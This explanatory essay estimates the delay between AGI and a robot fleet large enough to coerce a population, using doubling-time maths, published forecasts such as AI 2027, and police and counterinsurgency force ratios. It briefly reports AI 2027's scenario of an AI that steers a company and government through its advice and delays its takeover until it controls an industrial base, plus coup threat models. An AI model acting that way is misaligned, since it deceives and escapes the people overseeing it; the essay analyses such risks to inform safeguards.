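# How robot-army timelines depend on doubling time, starting capacity and scarce inputs

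## What has to happen between AGI and a robot army?

Forecasters of AI use "robot army" to mean a force of machines large enough to make a population obey without human soldiers or police. They usually expect such a force to become possible some time after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do remotely, at a competitive cost. There is a lag between the two because AGI is software, while a robot army is several million robots that somebody has to design, build and keep running. The length of that lag is hard to predict.

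The lag matters because rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a research report on how a small group might use AI to seize a state, argues that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, which spreads power through society. AI systems loyal to a single person could take over all of those jobs. Jobs that involve physical force would require robots, and once robots filled them, soldiers could no longer protect people by refusing to fire. Strikes and civil disobedience might stop working too, since the ruler could replace the strikers.

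Forethought also points out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army out of it. Seizing a capital may therefore take far fewer robots than holding a country for years, and the lag discussed here concerns holding a country. The length of that lag determines how much time a society has to decide who commands the robots. Forethought recommends, for example, that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. A legislature could plausibly write that into law with five years of warning, but probably not with nine months.

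Three stretches of time make up the lag. Design time, D, runs from AGI until engineers have a robot that does the job reliably in the field and is ready for mass production. If they already had one on the day AGI arrived, D would be zero. Factory latency, L, is the wait between deciding to build or convert factories and the first output from them, while managers order machine tools, sign up suppliers and get the lines to run. After that comes the build-up, the time the factories take to turn out the target fleet, N:

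lag = D + L + build-up time

Adding the three assumes that each starts when the previous one ends. A government in a hurry might start building factories before the design was final. Part of L would then overlap with D, but the government would risk tooling the factories for the wrong robot. It might also already own some suitable robots, in which case N is only the number it still needs.

### How long the build-up takes

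D and L are plain waiting times. The build-up needs some mathematics, because output grows while the fleet accumulates.

Say the factories open at a rate of P robots a year, and that this rate doubles every T years. After t years the rate is P × 2^(t/T). The fleet is everything made up to then, which is the area under the rising curve of output, and integration gives

fleet after t years = (P × T / ln 2) × (2^(t/T) − 1)

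Here ln 2, about 0.693, is the natural logarithm of 2. It comes in because output climbs continuously and doesn't jump once a year: a factory that opens at 200,000 robots a year and reaches 400,000 a year later has made about 289,000 in between. Now set the fleet equal to N and solve for t:

build-up time = T × log2(1 + N × ln 2 / (P × T))

Log2 gives the number of doublings (log2 of 8 is 3, because going from 1 to 8 takes three doublings), so the build-up time is that number multiplied by the time each doubling takes.

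Each extra year of design or factory latency delays the robot army by a year. A longer doubling time stretches the whole build-up, though slightly less than proportionally, because the original factories have longer to contribute. The target and the starting output matter much less, because they enter only through their ratio, N/P, inside a logarithm. Making both ten times larger doesn't change the date. Once the target is many times the first year's output, doubling the target adds slightly less than one doubling time. So if the doubling time, T, is short, a forecaster can be badly wrong about the size of the force and still get roughly the right year.

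This example uses the round numbers P = 200,000 robots a year, T = 1 year and N = 3 million, which are illustrative and not anyone's forecast.

| Year of build-up | Output rate at year's end (per year) | Robots made in the year | Fleet at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400,000 | 289,000 | 289,000 |
| 2 | 800,000 | 577,000 | 866,000 |
| 3 | 1,600,000 | 1,154,000 | 2,020,000 |
| 4 | 3,200,000 | 2,308,000 | 4,328,000 |

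The build-up to 3 million robots takes about 3.5 years. In the formula, N × ln 2 / (P × T) is 10.4, and adding one gives 11.4, whose log2 is 3.5. Adding a design time of one year and a factory latency of nine months brings the lag to about 5.3 years. A year before the fleet is complete, someone tracking only its size would see fewer than half of the 3 million robots.

The formula has no term for robots that wear out. When output doubles every year, this omission matters fairly little because most of the fleet is always new. If each robot lasted three years, the build-up in the example would take about three weeks longer. But if each lasted only one year, it would take 4.4 years instead of 3.5.

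### Kokotajlo's guess of January 2025

Some published estimates are far shorter than 5.3 years. One of the shortest came in January 2025 from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI. The writer Benjamin Todd had estimated that converted car factories might be making a billion humanoid robots a year in under five years, and Kokotajlo responded with two guesses of his own.

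The first involved no advanced AI. Kokotajlo imagined a repeat of the Second World War in which everybody thinks humanoid robots are the key to victory. He used combat aircraft for comparison. By his rough reading of the data, their production rose tenfold in the first year or two and then roughly doubled each year. From this he guessed that robot production would grow tenfold a year, from 10,000 a year at the start to a billion a year five years later.

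Output that grows tenfold a year doubles about every 3.6 months. His own comparison with aircraft production doesn't really support five such years in a row. If robot output grew tenfold for two years and then doubled yearly, as he thought aircraft output had, it would reach 8 million a year after five years rather than a billion. The difference hardly matters for a fleet of 3 million, which would take 2.8 years to build with sustained tenfold growth and 3.5 years on the slower path.

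Kokotajlo's second guess put superintelligence in charge. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, which goes well beyond AGI. He supposed that such an AI could study everything the leading robot, car and rocket companies had learned over two decades. Within a week it might produce a plan for refitting existing factories. The refit might take six months, after which the factories might make about a million robots a year. He expected production to reach a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligence.

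In the terms above, D is one week, L is half a year and P is a million. Output has to double ten times in the remaining six months to grow from a million a year to a billion, which implies a doubling time of 18 days. A fleet of 3 million would then exist a little over nine months after superintelligence.

Kokotajlo supported these settings mostly by comparing companies. He argued that SpaceX seems to get things done perhaps five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin, and that a superintelligence should be at least as far ahead of SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, as Musk is ahead of a typical competitor. That is some reason to expect quick planning and a quick refit. It is much weaker support for a doubling time of 18 days, because speeding up his human-only case fivefold gives about three weeks only if one already accepts the tenfold growth. He acknowledged that the argument was loose,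 saying he would "hand-wave" over the biases that might push his number either way. The robots he had in mind could replace factory and construction workers, but they might need frequent charging and might wear out after a year, so they could not necessarily police a city.

### The build-out in *AI 2027*

Later in 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and two colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research and the world changes within a few years. It has two endings. In the one where the United States and China race, superintelligence arrives in December 2027 and the robot build-out takes place during 2028. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI acts as central planner and the usual permits don't apply. Trillions of dollars flow into the zones. Human workers build the factories, following detailed instructions that the AI sends to their phones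 and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the zones are producing a million new robots a month. On its own, the zone economy would double in about a year, and trade with the ordinary human economy makes it double faster.

A million robots a month is 12 million a year, about one-eightieth of the billion a year that Kokotajlo had guessed for the same point, one year after superintelligence. The lower rate would delay the robot army by about six months at most. Even if the zones had made nothing usable before the last day of 2028, they would need less than three more months to make 3 million robots. The force would be there by the end of March 2029, fifteen months after superintelligence, compared with nine or ten months on Kokotajlo's earlier settings.

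The table compares the four cases for a fleet of 3 million. D, L, P and T are calculated from the published figures, and for *AI 2027* all of 2028 counts as waiting time.

| Case | Clock starts at | D + L (years) | P (robots a year) | T | Years to 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | AGI | 1.75 | 200,000 | 1 year | 5.3 |
| Kokotajlo, humans only | decision to build | 0 | 10,000 | 3.6 months | 2.8 |
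| Kokotajlo, superintelligence | superintelligence | 0.5 | 1 million | 18 days | 0.8 |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | superintelligence | 1 | 12 million | 1 year | 1.2 |

The last row counts every robot the zones make toward N, which should include only machines that can coerce people. In *AI 2027*, most of the new manufacturing capacity goes into building more capacity, and only some of it into weapons. The scenario's other ending, in which the leading company slows down, has a similar build-out, and its robot count includes vehicles and assembly-line equipment, some of it fixed to the floor. If only one robot in five could coerce people, the zones would have to make 15 million to field 3 million. At 12 million a year with yearly doubling, that would take about eleven months instead of three, and the fifteen months would become almost two years.

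The scenario also depicts a takeover by AI, not by a human ruler waiting for an army. The takeover comes in 2030, but that date is a poor guide to how long it takes to build the robots. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland put the point of no return at about the end of 2027, before the build-out, because by then the AI already steers the company and the government through its advice. The AI delays its takeover until it is sure of an industrial base that needs no human help. Lifland added that the authors had no strong view on the exact timing and that robot doubling times are hard to predict.

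### What the authors have since changed

A note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 explains that 2027 was its authors' single most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. Their forecasts have since moved in both directions. They now track a milestone called the automated coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August the group judged that real progress was running at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. It also said that its dates are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no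 government slowing it.

For robots, the more important revision is to the time between automated coding and superintelligence. The scenario allows nine months, from March to December 2027. Lifland told AXRP that his median is now two years, counted from a slightly easier coding milestone. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's next scenario, is a recommendation and not a prediction, but it gives 2030 as the year superintelligence would have arrived if the American and Chinese governments had not acted. If the older scenario's robot figures carried over unchanged, output would reach a million robots a month in about 2031.

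### AGI or superintelligence as the starting point

The two shortest estimates in the table are measured from superintelligence, but the lag is measured from AGI, which can come years earlier. Definitions of AGI also vary. In its AGI forecasts, the AI Futures Project uses the term for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That is a higher bar than doing remote work at a competitive cost, but a lower one than superintelligence.

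Converting "nine months after superintelligence" into a lag from AGI means adding the time between AGI and superintelligence, then subtracting the time saved by work done in between. If the gap were two years, Kokotajlo's settings would give a lag of at most 2.8 years. Two years is probably a high estimate, since Lifland's two years begin at automated coding and AGI would normally come later. The real lag could be well below 2.8 years, because work on the robot army can start before superintelligence. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the company starts buying car factories in February 2028, when its AI is already better than top experts at nearly everything, and superintelligence arrives in April.

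Still, AGI on its own supports much less extreme settings. It would supply as many competent engineers and managers as the computers can run, which ought to shorten D and perhaps L, but it doesn't obviously justify a one-week factory plan or output that doubles every 18 days. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on how AI could speed up physical production, starts closer to AGI. In its first stage, AI directs human workers and physical output rises perhaps tenfold within a few years. Robot factories that copy themselves about once a year come only after that. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* is more conservative still, and assumes ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers throughout. Dates from these sources aren't directly comparable with dates from Kokotajlo's guess, because they rest on different assumptions.

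Governments could also hold back superintelligence for a long time after AGI. That is the plan in *AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo described to the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Under the plan, countries would pause at expert-level AI in the mid-2030s and cap economic growth at one doubling a year. The superintelligence settings would not apply in those years. But if robot output grew only as fast as the capped economy, it would still double every year, as in the 5.3-year example.

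## How many robots would mass coercion take?

The examples so far have assumed a target fleet, N, of 3 million robots. No government has yet used machines to subdue a population, so the best check on that number is how many people the job takes. Estimates based on ordinary policing are low, and those based on forces that fight a revolt or occupy a country are much higher.

### Police per head

The United States had about 770,000 sworn officers in 2024, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Policing* (2021, updated May 2026). That is 2.3 officers per 1,000 people in a population of about 340 million. The rate changes slowly. The Bureau of Justice Statistics put it at 2.23 in 1992 and 2.51 in 2008. The European Union has more police for its size, with 1,537,588 officers in 2023, according to Eurostat's *Police, court and prison personnel statistics* (2025). Rates vary widely among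 its members, according to the Eurostat figures in Protothema's *Europe's Most Heavily Policed Countries*. Ireland's figure below comes from the Law Society of Ireland.

| Place | Year | Police per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 2020 | 1.4 |
| China (with assistant police) | 2017 | 2.1 |
| United States | 2024 | 2.3 |
| Ireland | 2024 | 2.6 |
| Germany | 2020 | 3.0 |
| European Union | 2023 | 3.4 |
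| Italy | 2020 | 4.0 |
| Xinjiang (with assistant police) | 2017 | 4.8 |
| Montenegro | 2020 | 7.3 |

China's place near the bottom of the table is misleading because its figure, 2.1 per 1,000, leaves out volunteers. That figure is an outside estimate that includes assistant police. Written testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2018) puts the public security ministry's own staff at 2 million in 2011, or about 1.5 per 1,000, also without volunteers. China Change's *China's Ministry of Public Security Issues a Three-Year Action Plan* (2023) describes a Shenzhen district of 4.5 million people that recruited 100,000 "voluntary police officers" in 29 days. These volunteers wear uniforms and carry batons, and they alone come to 22 per 1,000 residents.

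Xinjiang, the region in western China where the state has detained an estimated 1.8 million Uyghurs and other Turkic people since 2016, is probably the closest modern example of mass coercion. Both Chinese figures in the table come from *Policing East Turkistan* (Carrdus, 2023) and exclude the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. Carrdus cites one estimate that the force had 200,000 members in the region in 2017. Adding them would bring the total to about 13 per 1,000 people, in a population of roughly 24 million. A second estimate puts a provincial contingent at no more than 30,000. Xinjiang has two contingents, so the total would then be nearer 7 per 1,000.

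### Where "20 per 1,000" comes from

The best-known benchmark for controlling a hostile population is 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants. It goes back to *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995) by James Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Quinlivan argued that force size should depend on the population and not on the number of rebels, because most of the force guards and controls ordinary people. He divided the total number of soldiers and police in past operations by the population.

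Quinlivan's results fell into three bands. The lowest, one to four per 1,000 people, included peacetime police and the American constabulary in occupied Germany, at 2.2. The United Nations mission in Cambodia also had a ratio of 2.2, but Quinlivan judged that it had no plausible capability for coercion. The middle band, four to ten, included India's campaign against Sikh militants in Punjab, at 5.7, and the American intervention in the Dominican Republic in 1965, at 6.6. The highest band, above ten, included British Malaya in 1952 and Northern Ireland, both at about 20.

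The ratio of 20 per 1,000 therefore describes two British campaigns. Quinlivan called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and said that large numbers were necessary for success but did not guarantee it. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016) counts only 13 cases behind his ratio. It became a rule anyway, and in 2006 the US Army and Marine Corps manual on counterinsurgency (campaigns against armed rebels) gave 20 per 1,000 as a minimum.

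Later tests on larger samples disagree. The most favourable, *Force Sizing for Stability Operations* (Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues, 2010), examined 41 conflicts. Its statistical model gives a government a 50 percent chance of success at 16 per 1,000 and a 75 percent chance at 40. Governments lost 10 of the 14 conflicts in which the ratio was below 15 per 1,000. But these results depend on counting a conflict as a success if the rebels failed to win militarily, even when the outcome was indecisive, and on using the population of the area where fighting took place, not of the whole country.

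Other studies found less support for the rule of 20 troops per 1,000 residents. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016) reviews several of them, including the institute's own analysis of 83 conflicts, which found no correlation between troops per inhabitant and the outcome. The number of troops per rebel did matter, at least when the rebellion was broadly popular. Governments with five or fewer troops per rebel lost every time, and those with ten or more won three-quarters of the time. A US Army study put the minimum at 2.8 troops per 1,000 residents, rising with the level of violence. Jeffrey Friedman, then a doctoral candidate at Harvard, found no support for the rule in 171 insurgencies. In his model, going from 5 to 80 troops per 1,000 residents raised the probability of success by less than 15 percent.

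Some of this weakness may be only apparent, because governments send more troops to the wars they are losing, which would hide any benefit from the troops. Still, 20 per 1,000 roughly marks a serious effort at control but is a poor predictor of who wins. It may also be too high for a ruler at home. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* finds that governments fighting in their own country have needed fewer troops per head than foreign forces. But those governments usually had some human supporters, and a ruler who depended on robots might have few.

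### From people to robots

At 20 per 1,000 inhabitants, the United States would need 6.8 million human enforcers and China, with about 1.4 billion people, would need 28 million.

The number of robots needed is the number of people needed divided by the number one robot replaces. A week has 168 hours, so a robot that never stopped would do the work of 4.2 officers on 40-hour weeks. If charging and repairs took up 30 percent of its time, it would do the work of about three. The usual assumption that one robot covers three shifts therefore already allows for charging and breakdowns, so deducting them again would count them twice.

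Adding a quarter to cover robots that people destroy or that sit in reserve brings the requirement to about 0.42 robots per human enforcer. The 30 percent and the extra quarter are both assumptions, since no police force has run robots like these on a large enough scale to measure the true rates.

| Force level | People per 1,000 | Robots, United States | Robots, China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policing | 2.3 (US), 2.1 (China) | 320,000 | 1.2 million |
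| Punjab | 5.7 | 810,000 | 3.3 million |
| Malaya, Northern Ireland | 20 | 2.8 million | 12 million |
| 75 percent chance of success (Kneece and colleagues) | 40 | 5.7 million | 23 million |

These figures run from roughly 300,000 to a little over 20 million. Forecasters who want a round range can use 300,000 to 30 million, with 3 million in the middle, but that range combines two very different countries. For the United States, the table supports about 300,000 to 6 million, and 3 million is a reasonable estimate for a serious effort at control. For China, it supports about 1 million to 23 million. A fleet of 3 million there would match the force ratio in Punjab, and reaching 20 per 1,000 would take 12 million.

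The low end of the range assumes that a population under coercion needs no more policing than one that mostly obeys the law voluntarily. That might be true once people had stopped resisting, as in occupied Germany. Before then, the Punjab row is a better minimum, because even that campaign, which critics accused of hundreds of disappearances and summary executions, needed 115,000 people for a state of 20 million. The number could also exceed the high end of 30 million. If robots were no more productive than people, China would need 56 million to reach 40 per 1,000.

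Soldiers in the field also work longer hours than police. If the typical enforcer in Malaya or Northern Ireland worked 70 hours a week, one robot would replace fewer than two of them, and the number of robots needed in the United States at 20 enforcers per 1,000 people would rise from 2.8 million to about 5 million.

Mass coercion would take fewer robots if resistance were local. Suppose revolt broke out in American cities with a combined 100 million inhabitants and the rest of the country stayed quiet. At a force level of 20 per 1,000 inhabitants in those cities and ordinary police levels elsewhere, coercion would take about 1.1 million robots.

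### Does surveillance reduce the number?

Cameras, phone tracking and AI to monitor them could let each enforcer cover more people, because robots would only have to go where they were needed. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese robocop can boost police patrol resources 10-fold, survey finds* describes a study by China's top police academy, which estimated from field data in Hangzhou that a typical robot could patrol 80 kilometres of streets and check more than 200 suspects a day, over ten times an officer's average workload. If that ratio held for all police work, fewer than 80,000 robots could replace every sworn officer in the United States. But the study measured patrolling and checking people, which are probably the easiest parts of the job to automate, and a robot that is subduing someone or guarding a building can't cover other places at the same time.

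Xinjiang is evidence that surveillance doesn't greatly reduce the number of police needed. Its surveillance is more invasive than anywhere else in China, yet it has more than twice as many police per head as the country as a whole. One reason may be that surveillance creates work for police, such as making arrests. Carrdus reports that in 2017 the region had 1.5 percent of China's population but 20 percent of its arrests. AI could still replace the people who watch the screens and sort the data. Halving the target for that reason, to about 1.4 million for the United States at 20 per 1,000, seems plausible, but nobody has yet produced the evidence needed to justify cutting it tenfold.

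### Which machines count

The number of robots needed depends heavily on what they can do. The law review article *Policing Police Robots* distinguishes robots that can use coercive force from those that only watch or provide support, and most police robots today are in the second group. Built In's *Brace Yourself, Robot Cops May Be Coming to a Police Force* describes a humanoid in Shanghai that directs traffic with hand signals and spoken commands, and a four-legged robot that New York police use to investigate suspicious packages.

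Drones are the cheapest machines and the easiest to overcount, because they can do only part of the work of coercion. A drone can follow a suspect, film a crowd, broadcast an order and, if armed, kill, but it cannot easily handcuff anyone, search a flat or guard a lobby for a week. A ruler who relied on drones would have few options between watching people and shooting them, and shooting strikers is a poor way to end a strike if the ruler still needs their work. Counting drones in full would make the target look easy to reach, since Ukraine alone makes eight million a year.

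A quadruped can go indoors, climb stairs, block a corridor and keep watch from the ground. With an arm, it can also open doors and move objects, but restraining a struggling person would be hard. Humanoids could in principle do the widest range of police work, because doors, cars, handcuffs and filing cabinets all suit a human body. Current humanoids are far from doing that work reliably against people who fight back.

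The targets in the table therefore refer to ground robots that can search, detain and hold a building. Drones would reduce the number of ground robots needed on patrol, but could not replace all of them. Factory robots don't automatically count either. RethinkX's *Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army*, despite its title, concedes that a worker robot would need hardening and secure command systems before it could serve as a soldier.

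### Seizing power and holding a country

Some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions, which usually amount to a few thousand soldiers. According to Forethought, more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Coups often work by making the outcome look inevitable, so that other units stay in their barracks and officials keep working. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company's chief executive uses drones to neutralise key military and government officials, then has a few thousand more drones patrol the capital.

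Even firmly controlling the capital would take few robots compared with the figures in the table. Washington has about 700,000 residents, so a force of 20 per 1,000 would be 14,000 people, or roughly 6,000 robots. Beijing, with 21 million residents, would take about 175,000 robots. Quinlivan thought an outside force had to control the capital quickly or lose its credibility, and a group staging a coup faces much the same problem.

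Holding the rest of the country would take millions of robots, because a ruler who wants to stop depending on the existing police and soldiers has to replace them. In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), James Lacey of the Marine Corps War College makes a related point about wars between states. He expects AI-run drone swarms to decide the opening battles, but warns that the loser may refuse to accept defeat. He quotes the historian T. R. Fehrenbach, who wrote that "you may fly over a land forever" but must defend it on the ground. Lacey takes this as a reason to keep human soldiers. Capable ground robots would weaken that argument, but drones alone would not.

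A small force could also grow into a large one. A group that seized the capital with a few thousand robots might keep the existing police obedient for a year or two through pay, fear and surveillance, while using the state's money and factories to build robots to replace them.

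## How long after AGI would a working robot design take?

Nobody yet sells a robot that can search a flat, detain someone who fights back and hold a building. Guesses at D, the time needed to design one after AGI, vary widely. Kokotajlo allowed a superintelligence one week to plan how to refit the factories. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wasn't assuming AGI, predicted in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years from their first profitable use.

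Few people have tried to estimate this. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that forecasters have thought hard about how good AI will get but rarely about how hard a particular technology is to develop. It recommends defining the technology concretely and stating what the AI can do before estimating the time. Epoch could think of only one person who had done this publicly, Damon Binder, in his work on how fast robot labour could build solar power. The fifth post in Binder's 2026 series on the AI industrial explosion asks a question close to the one about D, which is whether anyone would know, given AGI, which robots to build in place of human workers. He thinks they probably would.

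### Binder's case for a short design time

People already fly drones, perform surgery and steer other machines remotely. Binder argues that an AGI able to do any remote job should be able to do this work too, given the same controls. People can operate an unfamiliar machine passably within hours and proficiently within months, and once one copy of an AI has learned a skill, every other copy can have it. Large models are too slow to correct a slipping grip, but robot companies already work around this by using a large model to choose actions and a small, fast one to move the joints.

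This step may not hold, because most remote jobs need a keyboard rather than a joystick, so an AI could meet the definition of AGI and still be clumsy. AI has developed unevenly in this way so far. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, points out that language models can solve olympiad mathematics at gold-medal level but can't write down the answer with a pencil. Binder accepts that a clumsy AGI is logically possible but thinks it unlikely. Even a clumsy AGI could do the work of the engineers who train robots, which would shorten D but not eliminate it.

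Binder then asks how much of the work needs a body. He starts with the US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and calculates the mix of industries in an economy that only makes more of itself, with chips and robots in place of workers. Construction, machinery and electrical equipment dominate that economy, while waiters, teachers and most other service workers disappear. He breaks the remaining occupations into tasks using O*NET, a database of what people do at work, and weights each task by the number of people who do it.

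Just over half of the tasks either disappear or could be done by a remote worker. Another 6 percent involve operating vehicles and machines such as cranes. Sensors could mostly take over the 8 percent that involve reading instruments or inspecting things. The remaining 33 percent require movement and manual dexterity. About half of this manual work happens in factories and a third outdoors. The rest is maintenance and repair, which is particularly hard to automate because breakdowns are rarely routine and often happen in cramped places.

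Much of Binder's evidence that robots could do the manual work comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. If a robot can load a dishwasher with a human at the controls, its body is good enough and only the software is missing. Teleoperators have used NEO, a $20,000 humanoid made by 1X, to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from a fridge and fold laundry. Because teleoperation is clumsy, these demonstrations probably understate what the body can do. But Binder concedes that the demonstrations include no heavy or forceful work, and that choreographed videos are little evidence of reliability.

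He guesses that only a few percent of the tasks would be beyond today's technology, especially routing loose cables and working by feel in places the robot can't see into. Manufacturers could change their designs to eliminate some of that work, and people could do the rest. Engineers would keep improving the robots while the factories were already expanding, so D would add little to the lag.

### Fifteen household tests

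Binder's optimism gets some support from tests that were expected to be very difficult for robots. In September 2025 Benjie Holson, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, challenged roboticists with fifteen everyday tasks, such as opening doors, turning a key and washing a greasy pan. He chose tasks just beyond the ability of robots that learn by copying human demonstrations. Those robots couldn't sense touch or the force at their wrists, and their fingers could do little more than open and close. Holson thought that spreading peanut butter would require sensing force and that handling a key would require many-fingered hands. He expected it to take a year to eighteen months for robots to do the hardest tasks.

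Physical Intelligence did 11 of the 15 tasks within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. The company gave a general robot-control model extra training on each task, usually with less than nine hours of data. Its robot had pincer grippers and no force sensors, so it judged pressure from camera images of the knife bending and the bread squashing. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes Holson admitting that he had been wrong about what the tasks required. He also cut his estimate for useful home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six.

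But Physical Intelligence reports an average success rate of only 52 percent, and Holson suspects that a different table, lamp or sock might have made the robot fail. The robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and couldn't peel an orange without a tool. Holson has since posted a harder set of tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics: Part II*, including hammering a nail flush with the wood and getting into a car and fastening the seat belt. Nobody had completed the set when Binder wrote.

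### Is touch indispensable?

Those results came in after Brooks argued that the wait would be long. He notes that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with roughly 1,000 at the tip of each finger. He also describes two videos from a laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are numbed, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

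More fundamentally, Brooks argues that machine learning succeeded with speech and images with the help of methods engineers had already developed for recording and transmitting sound and pictures while keeping what people need to make sense of them. Nobody has developed such methods for touch. Video shows where the hands went but not what they felt, and he doubts that training on any amount of it would make a robot dexterous.

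Physical Intelligence's results are evidence against part of this, because vision was enough for several tasks that seemed to need touch. A manipulation researcher who commented on the essay also read the match experiment differently, struck that the woman needed only about 20 seconds to find a way to manage without touch after relying on it all her life. Touch sensors are also improving. Asian Robotics Review's *Impatient for Results?* describes a robot hand with over 1,000 touch sensors in each fingertip, about as many as Brooks counts in a human fingertip. The control model in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* uses fingertip sensors as well as cameras.

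Brooks's argument is strongest for tasks where a camera can't see, such as reaching into a bag and picking out the right object by feel. Binder expects this kind of work to take longest to automate. Factories can mostly avoid it, because engineers can arrange for the parts to stay in view. But police search a suspect's clothes by feel at almost every arrest, so a robot enforcer would need to do the same. Body scanners could replace some of those searches, as they do at airports, but probably not in a stairwell.

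### The shortage of training data

Robots are short of other data besides touch. Developers train language models on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* reports that the largest robot datasets hold about a million episodes, each a record of one task from start to finish. Collecting episodes is slow and expensive. Simulation is cheaper, but simulated objects often don't behave like real ones, so engineers need a lot of real data to correct the simulator.

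That comparison is already becoming outdated, because companies have begun to train robots on recordings of people. The robot maker Figure has a collection called Index, which grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* by the Chinese outlet 腾讯科技 (Tencent Technology). That comes to some 18 million hours a year. To test how much this data helps, Figure sent its humanoids into 30 homes they had never entered to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and published the results in September 2026. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the robots completed 56 percent of the trials, compared with 9 percent for a model trained without Index.

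Figure scored the test strictly. A robot that put away twelve toys out of thirteen failed, and so did one that needed a human to step in for safety. But the model had already trained on all three chores elsewhere, so the test measured whether a skill carries over to new homes and objects, which is easier than learning a new chore on arrival.

AGI could write better simulators and design models that learn more from each recording. It would still need experience of the physical world, but enough robots could gather that quickly. Ten thousand robots practising 20 hours a day would collect 18 million hours in three months. If capable robots are common by the time AGI arrives, the data shortage would probably delay a working design by months rather than a decade.

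Data on people who resist would be harder to get. Very few recordings exist of a robot trying to restrain someone, and volunteers in a training hall don't behave like frightened or angry people.

### What robots can do in late 2026

At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. The winning robot a year earlier took 21.5 seconds. But Nature Portfolio's *博尔特也拦不住这届机器人，但它们还不会钉钉子* (2026) reports that robots at the 2026 games struggled to hammer nails into a board. In the article, Karen Liu, a computer scientist at Stanford, explains that a sprinting robot only has to follow a path fixed in advance, with every movement known to the millisecond.

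The hammering results are a problem for Binder's argument, because some of the robots missed the nails even when a team member wearing control gloves directed every movement. This suggests that the hands were at fault as well as the software. Liu attributes the failures to the robot hand touching the tool over too small an area to apply much force. Binder would answer that the hammer can be bolted to the arm, which is a good solution for a factory.

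Endurance feats have also relied on preparation. In April 2026 a humanoid finished a half marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human record. Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) notes, however, that it had a premapped course and a crew of handlers. Jonathan Hurst, a robotics professor quoted in OPB's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026), says the proper measure is hours of autonomous work in warehouses and factories.

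By that measure progress is modest. According to the Stanford review, some humanoids are ready for simple assembly and inspection in orderly industrial settings. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reports that humans are still faster in car factories. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 humanoids into its warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed. GXO would presumably want them sooner if it fully trusted them.

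### From the factory to the street

Binder's case for factory robots depends on the owner being able to rearrange the building to suit the robot, mount tools on its arm and leave the awkward jobs to people. These workarounds don't help a robot that has to enter a stranger's flat, where it must deal with the stairs, furniture and locked door as they are. Leaving the awkward jobs to people would also bring back the human enforcers the ruler wanted to replace.

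Stairs are probably a temporary problem. Speakers at a conference covered by Fortune (2025) said that many robots still struggled with them, but engineers can test robots on as many staircases as they need. Rain and cold call for ordinary engineering already used in outdoor machinery. Battery life is a minor problem. Blake (2026), in *Four Key Roadblocks for Humanoid Robot Deployment in 2026*, puts the running time of humanoids at two to four hours. A robot that worked for three hours and charged for one and a quarter would be off duty about 30 percent of the time, which the fleet estimates above already allow for.

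Crowds are harder, because a full-size humanoid is dangerous when it falls. Its motors put energy into the legs to keep it upright, and if it falls anyway, the legs can hit people hard. Brooks calculates that a robot twice as large in every dimension needs at least eight times the energy, and he advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size one. Commercial makers have to solve this before they can sell to households. A government that didn't care about injuries could deploy the robots anyway, so in this respect a police robot might be ready before a home robot. The police robot would still have to remain useful after a crowd pushed it over.

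Jamming matters if the robot's decisions come from a distant data centre. The Stanford review describes two battlefield remedies: more autonomy on board, or a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the machine. A cable wouldn't survive long in a riot, so a robot enforcer would need enough onboard computing power to keep working when the link failed.

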